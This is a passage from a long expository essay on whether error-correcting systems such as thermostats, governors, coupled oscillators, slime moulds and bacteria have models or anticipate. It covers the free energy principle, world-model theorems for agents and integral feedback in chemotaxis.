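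The observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins, what the agent is trying to do, and which regulating set explains its success. The choice of regulating set can change how confident the agent seems. The heater has a smaller regulating set that contains only "on" at 19 degrees and "off" at 20. An observer who chooses this set will say the heater is certain of the exact temperature, while one who chooses the larger set will say it is unsure, even though the heater works the same way in both cases.

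But an observer can't make every system a good regulator of the room. If the heater is stuck on, the temperature rises every minute and eventually leaves any range the observer might choose. No regulating set exists, so the observer can't interpret the heater as keeping the room between 18 and 22 degrees. Virgo and colleagues compare this to Dennett's real patterns, since the behaviour that makes an interpretation possible is there whether or not anyone adopts it. They suggest that we might reduce the observer's role by scoring the possible choices, or by defining an organism's good set as all the states in which it still exists.

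Attributed beliefs can also be consistent but wrong. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, study problems in which an agent has to act on incomplete evidence about something hidden. They interpret a system as an agent if its internal states correspond to probabilities that follow Bayes' rule, and its actions are the best ones given those probabilities and some goal. Whether this is possible depends only on the system, so an agent moved to a strange environment can still reason consistently from a false model. Biehl and Virgo judge an interpretation by whether it fits what happens inside the system, whereas Dennett judged it by whether it improves an observer's predictions. Their criterion allows even a machine with no outputs to count as modelling its own influence on the world.

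### Agents that must have learned how the world works

Richens and colleagues use a stronger sense of "model". They ask when someone who knows only an agent's policy could work out the actual probabilities of each action's possible results.

Suppose a robot looks after a boiler that lights on 70 per cent of attempts. Before the next ten attempts, the robot must ring either a red bell or a blue bell. If it rings the red bell, it succeeds if the boiler lights at most k times. If it rings the blue bell, it succeeds if the boiler lights more than k times. We then ask which bell it would ring for each value of k. When k is 6, the boiler has a 65 per cent chance of lighting more than six times, so the robot should ring the blue bell. When k is 7, the boiler has a 62 per cent chance of lighting at most seven times, so the robot should ring the red bell. If we know only that an optimal robot switches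 bells between 6 and 7, we can conclude that the boiler lights on between about 65 and 74 per cent of attempts. With a hundred attempts and a switch between 69 and 70, the range narrows to between 69.4 and 70.4 per cent.

The theorem extends this method to agents that sometimes fail. If p is the true probability of a result, the recovered probability differs from it by at most

√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

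Here n is the largest number of successive sub-goals for which the agent's competence is guaranteed, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success may fall short of the best possible. If a robot can achieve goals with up to 101 sub-goals at least 90 per cent as often as the best possible robot, and a boiler lights on 70 per cent of attempts, the recovered probability of lighting would be off by at most 0.07. The error can be larger relative to the probability when an event is rare, so an imperfect agent may know very little about rare events.

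This result assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can observe every state and reach any state from any other. The probabilities must stay constant, and the agent must have at least two actions and choose between them without randomness. In experiments with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error, even from agents that failed completely at some of their goals.

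*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and to agents that choose partly at random. For the random ones, δ has to be below one half, and the boiler shows why. The chances of meeting the red and blue conditions add up to 1, so a robot that chooses a bell by tossing a coin succeeds half the time for every k. It therefore always does at least half as well as the best robot, although its choices contain no information about the boiler. Cifuentes also shows that a much smaller collection of goals is enough to recover the probabilities.

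In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that an agent whose decisions stay nearly optimal under a wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. They give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already had some treatment. To assess their risks without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. The proof assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and that its decision doesn't affect the conditions that determine its success. The second assumption excludes a thermostat, but Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases.

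Even then, the thermostat would not need a model of the walls, because the same rule would leave the room only slightly cooler if they leaked heat twice as fast. If both temperatures are good enough for the owner, nobody can work out from the rule how leaky the walls are. The robot with the bells, however, needs different policies in different environments. When k is 5, it should ring the blue bell if the boiler lights on 70 per cent of attempts and the red one if it lights on 30 per cent. If we ask about enough goals, the right choices depend on the details of the environment.

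Having many goals doesn't guarantee that an agent has a model of the world if the goals are all immediate. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must reach at its very next step, even though its policy puts no limits on the probabilities of each action's outcomes. Such an agent has to choose the action that is most likely to work, but we can't infer from its choice how likely that action is to work.

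In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from repeated perception and action without internal representations. The thermostat fits his proposal, because it measures the result of the leak instead of predicting it. The theorems count against the proposal for agents that can pursue many long-term goals. But they show only that a model is encoded in the policy, and Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses it to plan. An observer could infer how often the boiler lights from a table that listed the right bell for every k, just as well as from a robot that worked out its choices.

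### Free energy as error

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most general theory of systems as error minimisers. It starts from a generative model, which gives the probability of hidden states of the world and of the observations they produce. The less probable an observation o is under this model, the greater its surprisal, −ln p(o). Variational free energy adds a second term for inaccurate beliefs:

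F = −ln p(o) + Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s|o)]

Here q(s) is the probability of hidden state s under the system's current belief, and p(s|o) is the probability of s given observation o, calculated by Bayes' rule. The second term is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so free energy is never less than surprisal.

Perception and action can both reduce free energy. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a window being open. The room feels cold nine times in ten when the window is open and once in ten when it is closed, so the overall probability of cold is 0.26 and its surprisal is 1.35. If the system senses cold but still gives the open window a probability of 0.2, its free energy is 1.86. If it raises that probability to 0.69, as Bayes' rule requires, its free energy falls to 1.35. Further changes in belief cannot lower it, but action can. If closing the window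 makes the room feel warm, the surprisal of the new observation is 0.30, and the minimum free energy falls to that value.

When all the uncertainty follows Gaussian bell curves, free energy becomes a sum of squared errors. The surprisal of a value y under a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ² is (y − μ)²/2σ², plus a constant. A small variance means that the model expects great accuracy, and so makes any error count for more. The inverse of the variance, 1/σ², is the precision, written π. Suppose that a thermometer reads y, that the system's best guess of the true temperature is μ, and that its model expects the room to be at about 20 degrees. Replacing the full belief with this single best guess gives approximately

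F = ½[π₁(y − μ)² + π₂(μ − 20)²] + constant

Consider a system that guesses a room's temperature from a thermometer reading and a prior expectation of 20 degrees. It minimises the sum of two squared errors, each weighted by precision. The first is the difference between the reading and the guess, and the second is the difference between the guess and the expectation. With a reading of 18.5 and equal precisions, the best guess is 19.25. If the expectation is nine times as precise as the thermometer, the best guess rises to 19.85, and most of the remaining error is between the guess and the reading. The system can reduce this error further only by changing the reading, for example by turning on a heater. The expectation then acts as a set point, and it is the only part of the equation that corresponds to wanting the room to be warm.

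Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, applies this idea to anything that persists as a distinct thing. A set of states called a Markov blanket separates the thing's internal states from the external states around it. Given the state of the blanket, the internal and external states are statistically independent, so someone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. The blanket includes sensory states, which the internal states do not influence, and active states, which the external states do not influence. Friston claims that if the thing also stays within a characteristic range of states for a long time, we can interpret its internal states as encoding beliefs about what lies outside and its active states as acting on those beliefs. He applies blankets at many scales, from parts of cells to brains, cities and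 planets.

### The Watt governor as an inference machine

The Watt governor, which Nagel used to illustrate independence, is also a good test of Friston's principle. A steam engine's flywheel turns a spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a metal ball. As the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder used the governor to argue that a system can do a demanding job without representing anything. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) compares his description of it with that of a governor that works like a computer. The computer-like governor would measure the flywheel's speed, use symbols to calculate a correction and then adjust the valve. The actual governor has no such sequence of steps, because the arms and the engine influence each other continuously.

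The philosopher William Bechtel objected that the angle of the arms does represent the engine's speed, since the valve uses it to respond to that speed. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* suggests that people resist this view mainly because the parts of the governor affect one another by physical force.

Van Gelder's description relies on ordinary mechanics. Let ω be the engine's speed, θ the angle of the arms from the vertical, G the load on the engine and I the flywheel's resistance to changes in speed. With k as a constant that relates the arms to the engine's turning force,

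I dω/dt = k cos θ − G

The engine keeps a steady speed when cos θ = G/k, so a heavier load leaves the arms lower and the valve further open. The equation for the arms implies that the square of the steady speed is inversely proportional to the load. A load 10 per cent heavier slows the engine by 4.7 per cent, much as a colder night lowers the temperature of the heated room.

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe the same device as performing inference. Its observation is the angle of its arms, and its generative model expects that angle to return to a resting value θ₀. Since the uncertainty is Gaussian, free energy is again a weighted sum of squared errors. The governor's "action" changes in whatever direction reduces this sum, at a rate proportional to the difference between the observed angle and its best guess. If the expectation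 is strong enough, the best guess stays at θ₀, and the equation for the action becomes

rate of change of action = −constant × (θ − θ₀)

Near the resting point, the engine's speed obeys an equation of exactly this form, so mechanics and inference give the same equation. The speed falls when the arms are above their resting angle and rises when they are below it.

The value θ₀ is the angle at which the arms settle under the present load. If someone connects another machine to the engine, the "expected" angle changes although nobody has altered the governor. Baltieri and colleagues also point out that we could equally treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. They conclude that a generative model can be an observer's implicit description of a system rather than something inside it. If virtually any system can be described as reducing prediction error, the description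 may explain little about cognition, although they still consider it a useful mathematical tool.

### Blankets in the model and in the world

Bruineberg and three co-authors made a related criticism of Markov blankets in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) explain in their reply, *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, that the critics distinguish two uses of the idea. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a tool for analysing a statistical model. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be, or at least to approximate, a real boundary, such as the one between a cell and its surroundings. Finding a Pearl blanket in a model does not show that a Friston blanket exists.

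Seth and colleagues agree that people should not confuse a Markov blanket used as a modelling tool with a real boundary, but they see a continuum between the two. A researcher can start with the blanket as a tool and then add detail about a particular boundary, such as the processes by which a cell maintains itself. As the model makes more specific claims about mechanisms, it becomes more reasonable to treat it as a description of the real system. They think the blanket can still be useful in such a model by specifying which parts concern the boundary.

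They make a similar distinction between being a model and having one. To an outside observer, the governor is a model of its environment, whereas a brain that generates predictions and corrects them is better described as having a model. They suggest that we are justified in saying a system has a model if doing so leads to new, testable predictions. The computer in the heated room meets this standard, because knowing that it relies on a model of the walls lets us predict that it will leave the room much too cold if the real walls leak heat faster than the model assumes. Saying that the governor has a model adds no predictions to those we already had from mechanics.

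Critics have also questioned the mathematics. Seth and colleagues cite Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, and also Aguilera and co-authors, on the limits of extending statistically identified blankets to systems that are not in equilibrium. A wall between a room and the outdoors illustrates one difficulty. Suppose the weather affects the wall's temperature and the wall affects the room's, but the weather and the room never affect each other directly. Let y, b and x be the temperatures of the outdoors, the wall and the room, measured from their averages:

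dy/dt = −y + noise
db/dt = y − b + noise
dx/dt = b − x + noise

If the three noises are independent and equally strong, the outdoor and room temperatures still have a correlation of about −0.04 when we hold the wall's present temperature fixed. The wall is therefore not a Markov blanket, even though it is the only physical connection between the two. The correlation remains because the room also depends on how warm the wall used to be. If the wall is at a certain temperature and the weather is mild, the wall has probably been warming up, so the room is likely to be slightly colder than it would otherwise be.

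A defender can reply that −0.04 is close to zero, and that an approximate blanket is enough for practical purposes. Alternatively, a defender can use Friston's definition to argue that a room without an exact blanket isn't a "thing" in the required sense. That would protect the principle from the counterexample, but the principle would then apply to far fewer objects than the phrase every "thing" suggests.

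Virgo and colleagues developed their theorem partly to understand Friston's argument without its approximations and technical assumptions, but they don't know whether the theorem and the argument are precisely related. One difference, Biehl and Virgo explain, is that the original versions of the free energy principle derive a system's model from its actual environment, so the model cannot be wrong about that environment in the way an attributed model can.

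### How far ahead a model looks

Some supporters of the free energy principle accept that it applies very widely, and distinguish kinds of goals by how far into the future a system's model extends. A cup of tea cools towards room temperature, which makes it goal-directed in a minimal sense, but we can explain the cooling without attributing expectations about the future to the tea. On this view, evolution also lacks foresight. A person who takes medicine to bring down a fever has a deeper model, because it includes what would happen with and without the medicine. Systems of this kind reduce expected free energy, which is the expected loss from a course of action minus the expected information gain.

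This proposal distinguishes the tea from the person, but it faces the problem that Baltieri and colleagues found with the governor: an observer can attribute a deep model to a device that lacks one. For example, a planner could control the heated room on a 5-degree night. Let x be the room's deviation from 18.5 degrees and h the heating above or below the resting rate of 1.35 degrees per hour. If the planner minimises the total of x² + 1.01h² over all future time, its best policy is h = −0.9x. The thermostat already follows this rule, so it responds to an open window exactly as the planner would, although it uses only the latest temperature reading.

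The proposal therefore has to be about models that systems have, not models that merely fit their behaviour. We could test for the difference by announcing at noon that the price of gas will triple at midnight. A planner that receives this information and looks a day ahead may heat the room more in the evening, while gas is still cheap, whereas the thermostat will do the same as on any other evening.

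## How error reduction can look like anticipation

The thermostat turns up the heating only after the room has begun to cool. Some other systems that merely correct errors act before the event they seem to be preparing for. The simplest example consists of two moving points.

### A follower that runs ahead

Calvo, Chialvo and colleagues, in *Anticipated synchronization*, describe a leader that moves along a line at constant speed and a follower that keeps correcting its own position. If x is the leader's position, y the follower's and v the leader's speed, then

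x'(t) = v
y'(t) = v + K[x(t) − y(t − τ)]

The follower has the leader's speed built in and adds a correction of strength K. The correction depends on the gap between the leader's current position, x(t), and the follower's position after a delay of τ, y(t − τ), meaning where the follower was a time τ ago. If the follower's past position is behind the leader's current one, the follower speeds up, and if it is ahead, the follower slows down. This is ordinary negative feedback with x(t) − y(t − τ) as the error, and the equation contains no future position.

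Suppose the follower is already where the leader will be after a time τ, so that y(t) = x(t + τ). A time τ ago, the follower was at x(t), where the leader is now. The error is therefore zero, and the follower moves at the leader's speed v, so it stays ahead.

To see whether the follower gets there from other starting points, let Δ(t) = y(t) − x(t + τ) be its distance from that position. Subtracting the leader's equation from the follower's gives

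Δ'(t) = −KΔ(t − τ)

Every deviation causes a change in the opposite direction after a delay. Deviations die out if Kτ is less than π/2, or about 1.57. At exactly π/2, the deviation can oscillate forever as sin(Kt), because each correction comes a quarter of a cycle late. Above π/2, the corrections make the oscillations grow.

With v = 1, τ = 2 and K = 0.4, Kτ is 0.8, and wherever the follower starts, it ends up 2 units ahead of the leader. Raising K to 1 raises Kτ to 2, and the swings then nearly double in size every cycle.

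### When the leader stops

If the leader in the stable pair stops for good, the follower runs on until it is about 3.25 units beyond the leader, swings back, and eventually settles 2.5 units beyond it. There the correction is 0.4 × (−2.5) = −1, which exactly cancels the built-in speed, so the error is permanent. An onlooker might have said that the follower knew where the leader was going, but it now seems to expect the leader to arrive at a place the leader will never reach.

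The apparent foresight came from the follower's built-in speed. Calvo and colleagues show that a follower whose built-in speed v′ differs from the leader's speed v settles at a distance of (v′ − v)/K from the position it would otherwise reach. If v′ is zero, this distance is −2.5 units, so the follower trails the leader by half a unit instead of running 2 units ahead. The original follower could run ahead only because its built-in speed matched the leader's, and the delay determined how far ahead it ran.

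### Leaders that are hard to predict

In 2000, the physicist H. U. Voss reported anticipation in chaotic systems, which are harder to predict than a leader moving at constant speed because small differences grow until long-range forecasts fail. As Ciszak, Marino and colleagues explain in *Dynamical mechanism of anticipating synchronization in excitable systems*, Voss coupled two identical chaotic systems so that the first influenced the second but not the reverse. With a suitable delay and coupling strength, the second system reached each state before the first did.

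Calvo and colleagues reproduced this with a simple chaotic rule. At each step, the leader multiplies its value by 1.1, adds 0.1 and keeps only the part after the decimal point. The follower does the same, but also adds a fraction of the difference between the leader's current value and the follower's own value six steps earlier. They recorded a pulse whenever either value was above a threshold. The leader's pulses were irregular, but when that fraction was 0.16, the follower produced each one six steps before the leader did.

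This works only if the coupling is between 0.1 and about 0.194. Multiplying by 1.1 enlarges every deviation by a tenth at each step, so a weaker coupling corrects too little to offset that growth, and a stronger one overcorrects.

Six steps is also a short time for this system, because a small difference grows only 1.77-fold in that time. Anyone who knew the rule and the present value could calculate the next six values by hand. Hernández-García, Masoller and Mirasso show in *Anticipating the dynamics of chaotic maps* that a follower can't run as far ahead of a more chaotic leader. It can run fewer than ten steps ahead when the multiplier is 1.1, one step when it is 1.5, and none when it is above 2. They add that a chain of followers, each running ahead of the one before, can reach further.

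In another arrangement, the follower is early because it receives the leader's signal before that signal affects the leader. *Synchronization of Chaos* (Eroglu, Lamb and Pereira, 2017) simulates a leader whose state affects its own motion only after a delay of 2 time units. The follower receives the same signal without the delay, so it does immediately what the leader will do later. Experimenters have obtained this effect with a pair of lasers.

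Systems that fire pulses, as nerve cells do, can anticipate in a third way. Ciszak and colleagues simulated a leader and a follower that both received the same disturbance, and found that the coupling made the follower easier to set off. At a disturbance strength of 1.61, neither fired. At 1.65 only the follower fired, which was a false alarm, and at 1.7 both fired, the follower first. Lengthening the delay could not make the follower fire before the disturbance arrived, because the disturbance caused both pulses.

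Real delays are rarely exact, but anticipation can survive some variation. Ortiz del Campo, Galla and Toral (2026) coupled two damped oscillators through two delays at once in *Anticipated synchronization in systems with distributed delay*. With delays of 0.7 and 0.9, the follower ran ahead of the other oscillator by about 0.8, the average of the two delays. When the delays were 1.3 and 1.5, the follower's oscillations grew without limit.

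### A slime mould and the missing cold spell

Living things can also act early without a brain. Saigusa, Tero and colleagues (2008), in *Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events*, studied the slime mould *Physarum polycephalum*, a large single cell that creeps about a centimetre an hour. They put pieces of it in narrow lanes at 26°C and 90 per cent humidity and measured the position of the front edge every ten minutes. Then they made the air cooler and drier, at 23°C and 60 per cent humidity, for three ten-minute periods at equal intervals. The moulds slowed down each time.

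After the third cold spell the air stayed warm and damp, but many moulds slowed down again when a fourth was due. In 121 trials with one-hour intervals, about 30 per cent did this once, 20 per cent twice and 10 per cent three times, and 40 per cent never did. Saigusa and colleagues counted a slowdown only if the lowest speed came at the time of the missing cold spell. A control group not given the three cold spells helped rule out the possibility that moulds simply slow down at that stage.

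The extra slowdowns soon stopped. When the experimenters gave a single new cold spell hours later, between 33 and 63 per cent of the moulds slowed down again an hour after it, depending on when the cold spell came. A single cold spell carries no information about an interval, so this looks like recalling the old rhythm. But it happened only with one-hour intervals, not with 40 or 80 minutes, and Saigusa and colleagues say it is unclear whether the mould can recall anything.

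"Amoebae Anticipate Periodic Events" proposes how a slime mould exposed to hourly cold spells could slow down when the next one is due without forecasting it. The cell contains many chemical rhythms with different periods. A cold spell pushes each rhythm towards the same point in its cycle, reducing the difference between its phase and a reference phase. Rhythms with a period of about an hour get the same push at the same point every time, so they fall into step. After the last cold spell, they reach their low point together an hour later, which slows the mould. Their periods differ slightly, so they gradually drift apart and the slowdowns fade. Rhythms with exactly the same period stay in step, and one more cold spell can bring the different groups together again.

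A simulation with 1,000 oscillators at each of 441 frequencies reproduced both effects, although no oscillator influenced any other. Such a mechanism would therefore be enough to produce them, but Saigusa and colleagues did not identify the chemicals that would have to act as the oscillators in the cell.

### Bacteria that prepare for the gut

The bacterium *Escherichia coli* regularly passes from the outside world into a mammal's gut. According to *The cognitive cell*, the temperature rises to as much as 37 degrees as soon as the bacterium enters the mouth, and oxygen becomes scarce later, when it reaches the gut. A cell that reacted only to present conditions would respond to the warmth by turning on its genes for coping with heat, and would not turn on its low-oxygen genes until oxygen ran short.

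Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) tested this by imitating the journey in the laboratory. They found that warming also switched on low-oxygen genes, and that a lack of oxygen switched on heat genes. To check whether this was just an accident of how the cell connects its genes, they let bacteria evolve under repeated heat shocks with plenty of oxygen, so that warmth no longer signalled a shortage. In the evolved bacteria, the two responses were no longer linked. According to *Natural Variation in Preparation for Nutrient Depletion Reveals a Cost–Benefit Tradeoff*, this suggests that the extra response is useless or harmful when no shortage follows.

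Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that *E. coli*'s response to two sugars matches the order in which it meets them in the gut, lactose first and maltose later. Lactose switches on the genes for digesting both sugars, but maltose switches on only its own. If the two sets of genes shared a switch, either sugar should activate both. Exposure to lactose also helped the bacteria do better when maltose arrived. Strains that evolved with lactose but no maltose afterwards stopped activating the maltose genes early.

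Mitchell and colleagues found a similar one-way pattern in wine yeast, where the stresses of early fermentation prepare the cells for later ones. *New Study on How Microbes Learn to Predict the Future* (Institute for Systems Biology, 2017) describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly exposed yeast to a new sequence, caffeine followed by a toxin. Within as few as 50 generations, the yeast began to protect itself against the toxin when exposed to caffeine.

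### Evolution, rhythm and learning

In the bacteria, natural selection built the regularity into the connections between genes. An individual cell may never have passed through a gut, and it need not revise anything when it meets lactose without maltose. Its descendants may lose the response if cells without it reproduce faster. "Learn" is a misleading word for what the yeast did over 50 generations, because the lineage changed through selection.

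Body clocks also come from evolution, but they keep time within an individual's life. *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals* describes cyanobacteria that photosynthesise by day and, just before dark, increase the activity of a nitrogen-capturing enzyme. Oxygen from photosynthesis would interfere with the enzyme during the day. If an experimenter shifts the hours of light, a body clock is wrong until its rhythm adjusts, and in constant light or darkness the rhythm may continue for a while before fading. The slime mould's rhythms resemble a clock in this way, but its recent experience determines which of them are in step.

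An individual can learn regularities from its own experience. An animal shivers when it gets cold, and if a signal regularly comes before the cold, the animal can learn to shiver at the signal. Its body then begins to produce heat before its temperature falls. It learned to do this from errors on earlier occasions. If the signal stops predicting cold, the animal can learn to stop shivering at it, whereas a bacterial lineage would need generations to make the corresponding change.

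These three kinds of storage can produce the same early response, so its timing alone does not show which one produced it. *Biological Prescience* points out that reliable patterns in the environment make change easier to predict, and that preparing in advance is most useful when responses take a long time and the environment is highly uncertain. Selection can favour an early response under those conditions whether or not the organism represents what is coming.

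### Does anticipation require a model?

In 1985 the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself and its surroundings and changes its present state according to the model's predictions about a later time. Not all of the cases above would count as anticipation under this definition, but the computer that could control the heated room, with its model of the walls, comes close.

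The systems theorist Daniel Dubois called anticipation of Rosen's kind "weak", because the forecast comes from a model of the system. In "strong" anticipation, it comes from the system's own workings. The names do not refer to how well either kind performs. In *On strong anticipation*, Stepp and Turvey (2009) developed the strong version, using coupled systems like Voss's as their main example. They take anticipating to mean just keeping ahead of something else, and attribute it to the leader and follower together, since the follower cannot do it alone.

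They also discuss how a baseball fielder gets to the right place to catch a high ball. The fielder could estimate the ball's speed and angle and calculate where it will land. Another proposal is that the fielder just watches how the ball climbs in the field of view. Suppose a batter hits a ball that initially travels upward and forward at 20 metres per second each. If we ignore air resistance and take gravity as 10 metres per second squared, it lands 80 metres away after 4 seconds. The table gives the ball's height divided by its horizontal distance from a fielder at each of three places.

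| Time after the hit | Fielder at 70 m | Fielder at 80 m | Fielder at 90 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 2 seconds | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 3 seconds | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The ratio rises steadily only for a fielder at the landing point. Its rise speeds up for a fielder too close to the batter and slows down for one too far away. A fielder can therefore reach the landing point without calculating where it is, by moving back when the rise speeds up and forward when it slows down. The error is the acceleration of the ball's image, which has a reference value of zero.

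Supporters of strong anticipation think such cases count against Rosen. Riegler, in *The Role of Anticipation in Cognition*, argues that many animals anticipate, though we would not credit them with a model of themselves. *Delayed feedback embedded in perception-action coordination cycles results in anticipation behavior* makes a similar point about lasers and electronic circuits, which cannot draw inferences. Rosen could reply that these systems only run ahead and do not anticipate in his sense, so this part of the dispute is about how to use the word "anticipate".

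Stepp and Turvey are right that the coupling term, K[x(t) − y(t − τ)], is not a model of the leader, but the follower may have a model elsewhere in its equation. Its built-in speed, v, matches the leader's motion, and when we set v to zero, the anticipation disappeared.

The Kalman filter, a standard engineering method for tracking moving objects, predicts an object's next position from a model and corrects the prediction after each measurement. Stepp and Turvey classify it as weak anticipation because its model is explicit. But a program could use the follower's equation in much the same way. It could store y as its forecast of the leader's position a time τ from now, compare each new measurement with the forecast it made a time τ ago, and use the difference to correct its present forecast. It would produce the same numbers as the moving follower. So if the program contains a model of the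 leader, the follower seems to contain one too.

Stepp and Turvey show that one system can run ahead of another without matching it exactly. In one simulation, a simple oscillator ran ahead of a more complicated, chaotic system. But the chaotic system spent most of its time circling at about the oscillator's rate, and the lead was only about a tenth of a cycle. When the chaotic system abruptly changed course, the oscillator made a large error.

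This kind of anticipation therefore needs some correspondence between the follower and what it follows. Whether that correspondence counts as a model depends on what "model" means, as it did for regulators in the previous section. Rosen's definition of anticipation also requires the system to use its prediction to change what it does now. The moving follower never does this, because its position ahead of the leader is only a result of its corrections.

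### Breaking the regularity

We can test whether a system uses a prediction in this way by breaking a regularity in its environment and checking whether its behaviour adjusts before any error occurs. The test is fair only if the system gets some sign of the change in advance, since even a person following a leader would overshoot if the leader stopped without warning.

Suppose someone walking a few steps ahead of a friend who always takes the same path sees a locked gate across it. If the walker understands what the gate means, they can turn back before the friend stops. The follower in the equation would keep going until the leader stopped, because the gate changes nothing in its equation before then. A modified follower that slowly adjusted its built-in speed to remove any lasting error would run past the leader's position before eventually returning to it.

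The system should also not have already learned the right response to the sign of the change. A walker who had often met locked gates could turn back out of habit. The devaluation tests described earlier avoid this problem by requiring a rat to combine two things it learned separately.

The experiments on microbes suggest how such a test might turn out, although they were not designed as one. *A Shift to Human Body Temperature (37°C) Rapidly Reprograms Multiple Adaptive Responses* reports that warming *E. coli* changed the activity of about 8 per cent of its genes. Within the first hour, genes for using oxygen became less active, as if the cells were already entering the gut. Four hours after the warming, gene activity was moving back towards a metabolism that uses oxygen, which suggests that the cells were by then responding to their actual conditions. The slime moulds also slowed down for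 a cold spell that did not come, but they had no sign that the series was over.

A system that fails the test may still have a model, but one that leaves out gates. Passing is better evidence that it has one, though a single success could be luck. An experimenter could test the fielder by turning off the stadium lights while the ball is in the air. A fielder who has worked out the landing point can keep running towards it in the dark, while one who relies on the ball's image no longer has an error to correct.

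## How error reduction can look like self-correction

The thermostat in the heated room never fully compensates for a cold night. A small change to its rule removes the remaining error, and the room then seems to detect the cold and correct for it.

### Heating that adds up the error

Suppose the error sets how fast the heater's output changes, instead of setting the output itself:

du/dt = k(r − T)

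The output rises while the room is below its set point and falls while the room is above it, so it stays constant only when the room temperature T equals the set point r. This condition doesn't depend on the outdoor temperature, so the room can settle only at 20 degrees. Engineers call this integral feedback because the output is the integral, or running total, of past errors.

On its own, the new rule is slow. Suppose each degree of shortfall raises the heating by 0.01 degrees per hour, every hour. When the temperature outside drops from 5 degrees to 0 and stays there, the room falls to 17.3 degrees over twelve hours, returns to 20 after a day and a half, and overshoots to 20.4 before settling. Engineers therefore usually keep the old rule and add the running total to it. If the total grows by 0.25 degrees per hour for each degree of error, every hour, the room dips to 19.6 two hours after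 the cold arrives. Six hours later it is within a tenth of a degree of 20.

The heating settles at 1.5 degrees per hour on the milder night and 2.0 on the colder one. Someone who knew how leaky the walls were could work out the outdoor temperature from these rates, even though the only sensor is indoors. But different causes can produce the same rate. A rate of 3.0 could mean that it is −10 degrees outside, or that it is 5 degrees outside and the walls have become twice as leaky.

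In *Signal integration and integral feedback control with biochemical reaction networks*, Andrews, Kochen and colleagues (2025) found that every network they studied that could add up a signal or perform integral feedback contained a substance with no particular level to settle at when they cut the feedback. The running total of the room's temperature error has the same property. If somebody else held the room at its target of 20 degrees, the total would stay at its current value, so the heater can keep giving heat when the error is zero.

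Integral feedback also has limits. If the temperature outside keeps falling by half a degree an hour, the room stays 0.2 degrees too cold until the fall stops. On a 25-degree day the room gets too warm, because the heater's output can't fall below zero. Andrews and colleagues describe a chemical version with a similar limit, because a substance's concentration can't fall below zero either.

### Why a bacterium stops reacting

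The bacterium *Escherichia coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by brief tumbles that point it in a new direction. It is too small to compare the concentration of food at its two ends, so it compares concentrations over time. When the concentration of an attractant, a substance it swims towards, increases, the bacterium tumbles less and keeps going. If the concentration then stays constant, the bacterium returns to its old tumbling frequency within minutes. Biologists call an exact return perfect adaptation.

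An onlooker might say that the cell has adjusted to its new surroundings. Receptors on the cell's surface cause tumbling when they are active. Attractant makes them less active, while small chemical tags called methyl groups make them more active. One enzyme, CheR, adds methyl groups at a constant rate, and another, CheB, removes them only from active receptors. When attractant rises, fewer receptors are active, so CheB removes methyl groups more slowly while CheR keeps adding them. Methyl groups build up and make the receptors more active, until CheB removes them as fast as CheR adds them.

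Barkai and Leibler (1997), in *Robustness in simple biochemical networks*, wrote this down in a simplified form. If A is the amount of active receptor, the number of methyl groups changes at the rate

V_R − V_B × A/(K + A)

Here V_R and V_B are the top speeds of CheR and CheB, and K is a constant that describes how CheB binds. The rate is zero only when

A = K × V_R/(V_B − V_R)

The attractant concentration doesn't appear in this formula, just as the weather doesn't appear in the condition T = r. The methyl groups serve as the running total.

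Earlier models could also produce adaptation, but only with precisely chosen reaction rates. If CheB also removed methyl groups from inactive receptors, rates that produced adaptation for one pair of attractant concentrations would not produce it for another. Barkai and Leibler tested a fuller version of their model by randomly altering its parameters. When they changed all of them by a factor of two, more than 80 per cent of the simulated cells still came within about 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied much more.

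In 1999, Alon, Surette and colleagues tested the prediction in living bacteria by changing the amounts of the proteins involved. Biocircuits' *Exact adaptation in the chemotaxis pathway*, a course chapter, says they varied CheR about a hundredfold, but the data points it reproduces cover only 0.4 to 5.7 times the normal amount. Across those points, the time to adapt fell from 22 minutes to one, and the resting tumble frequency rose from 0.19 to 0.65 per second. The precision of adaptation, a ratio where 1 is perfect, stayed between 0.82 and 1.16. Cells with no CheR did not adapt.

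In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control* (2000), Yi, Huang and colleagues proved that Barkai and Leibler's model contains integral feedback, and argued that any system must have some form of it to adapt perfectly despite changes in its parameters. Xiao and Doyle, in *Robust Perfect Adaptation in Biomolecular Reaction Networks*, describe the equivalence between such adaptation and integral feedback as well known for a large class of systems. The proof concerns the model rather than real cells, and *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that strictly perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that near-perfect adaptation may be good enough.

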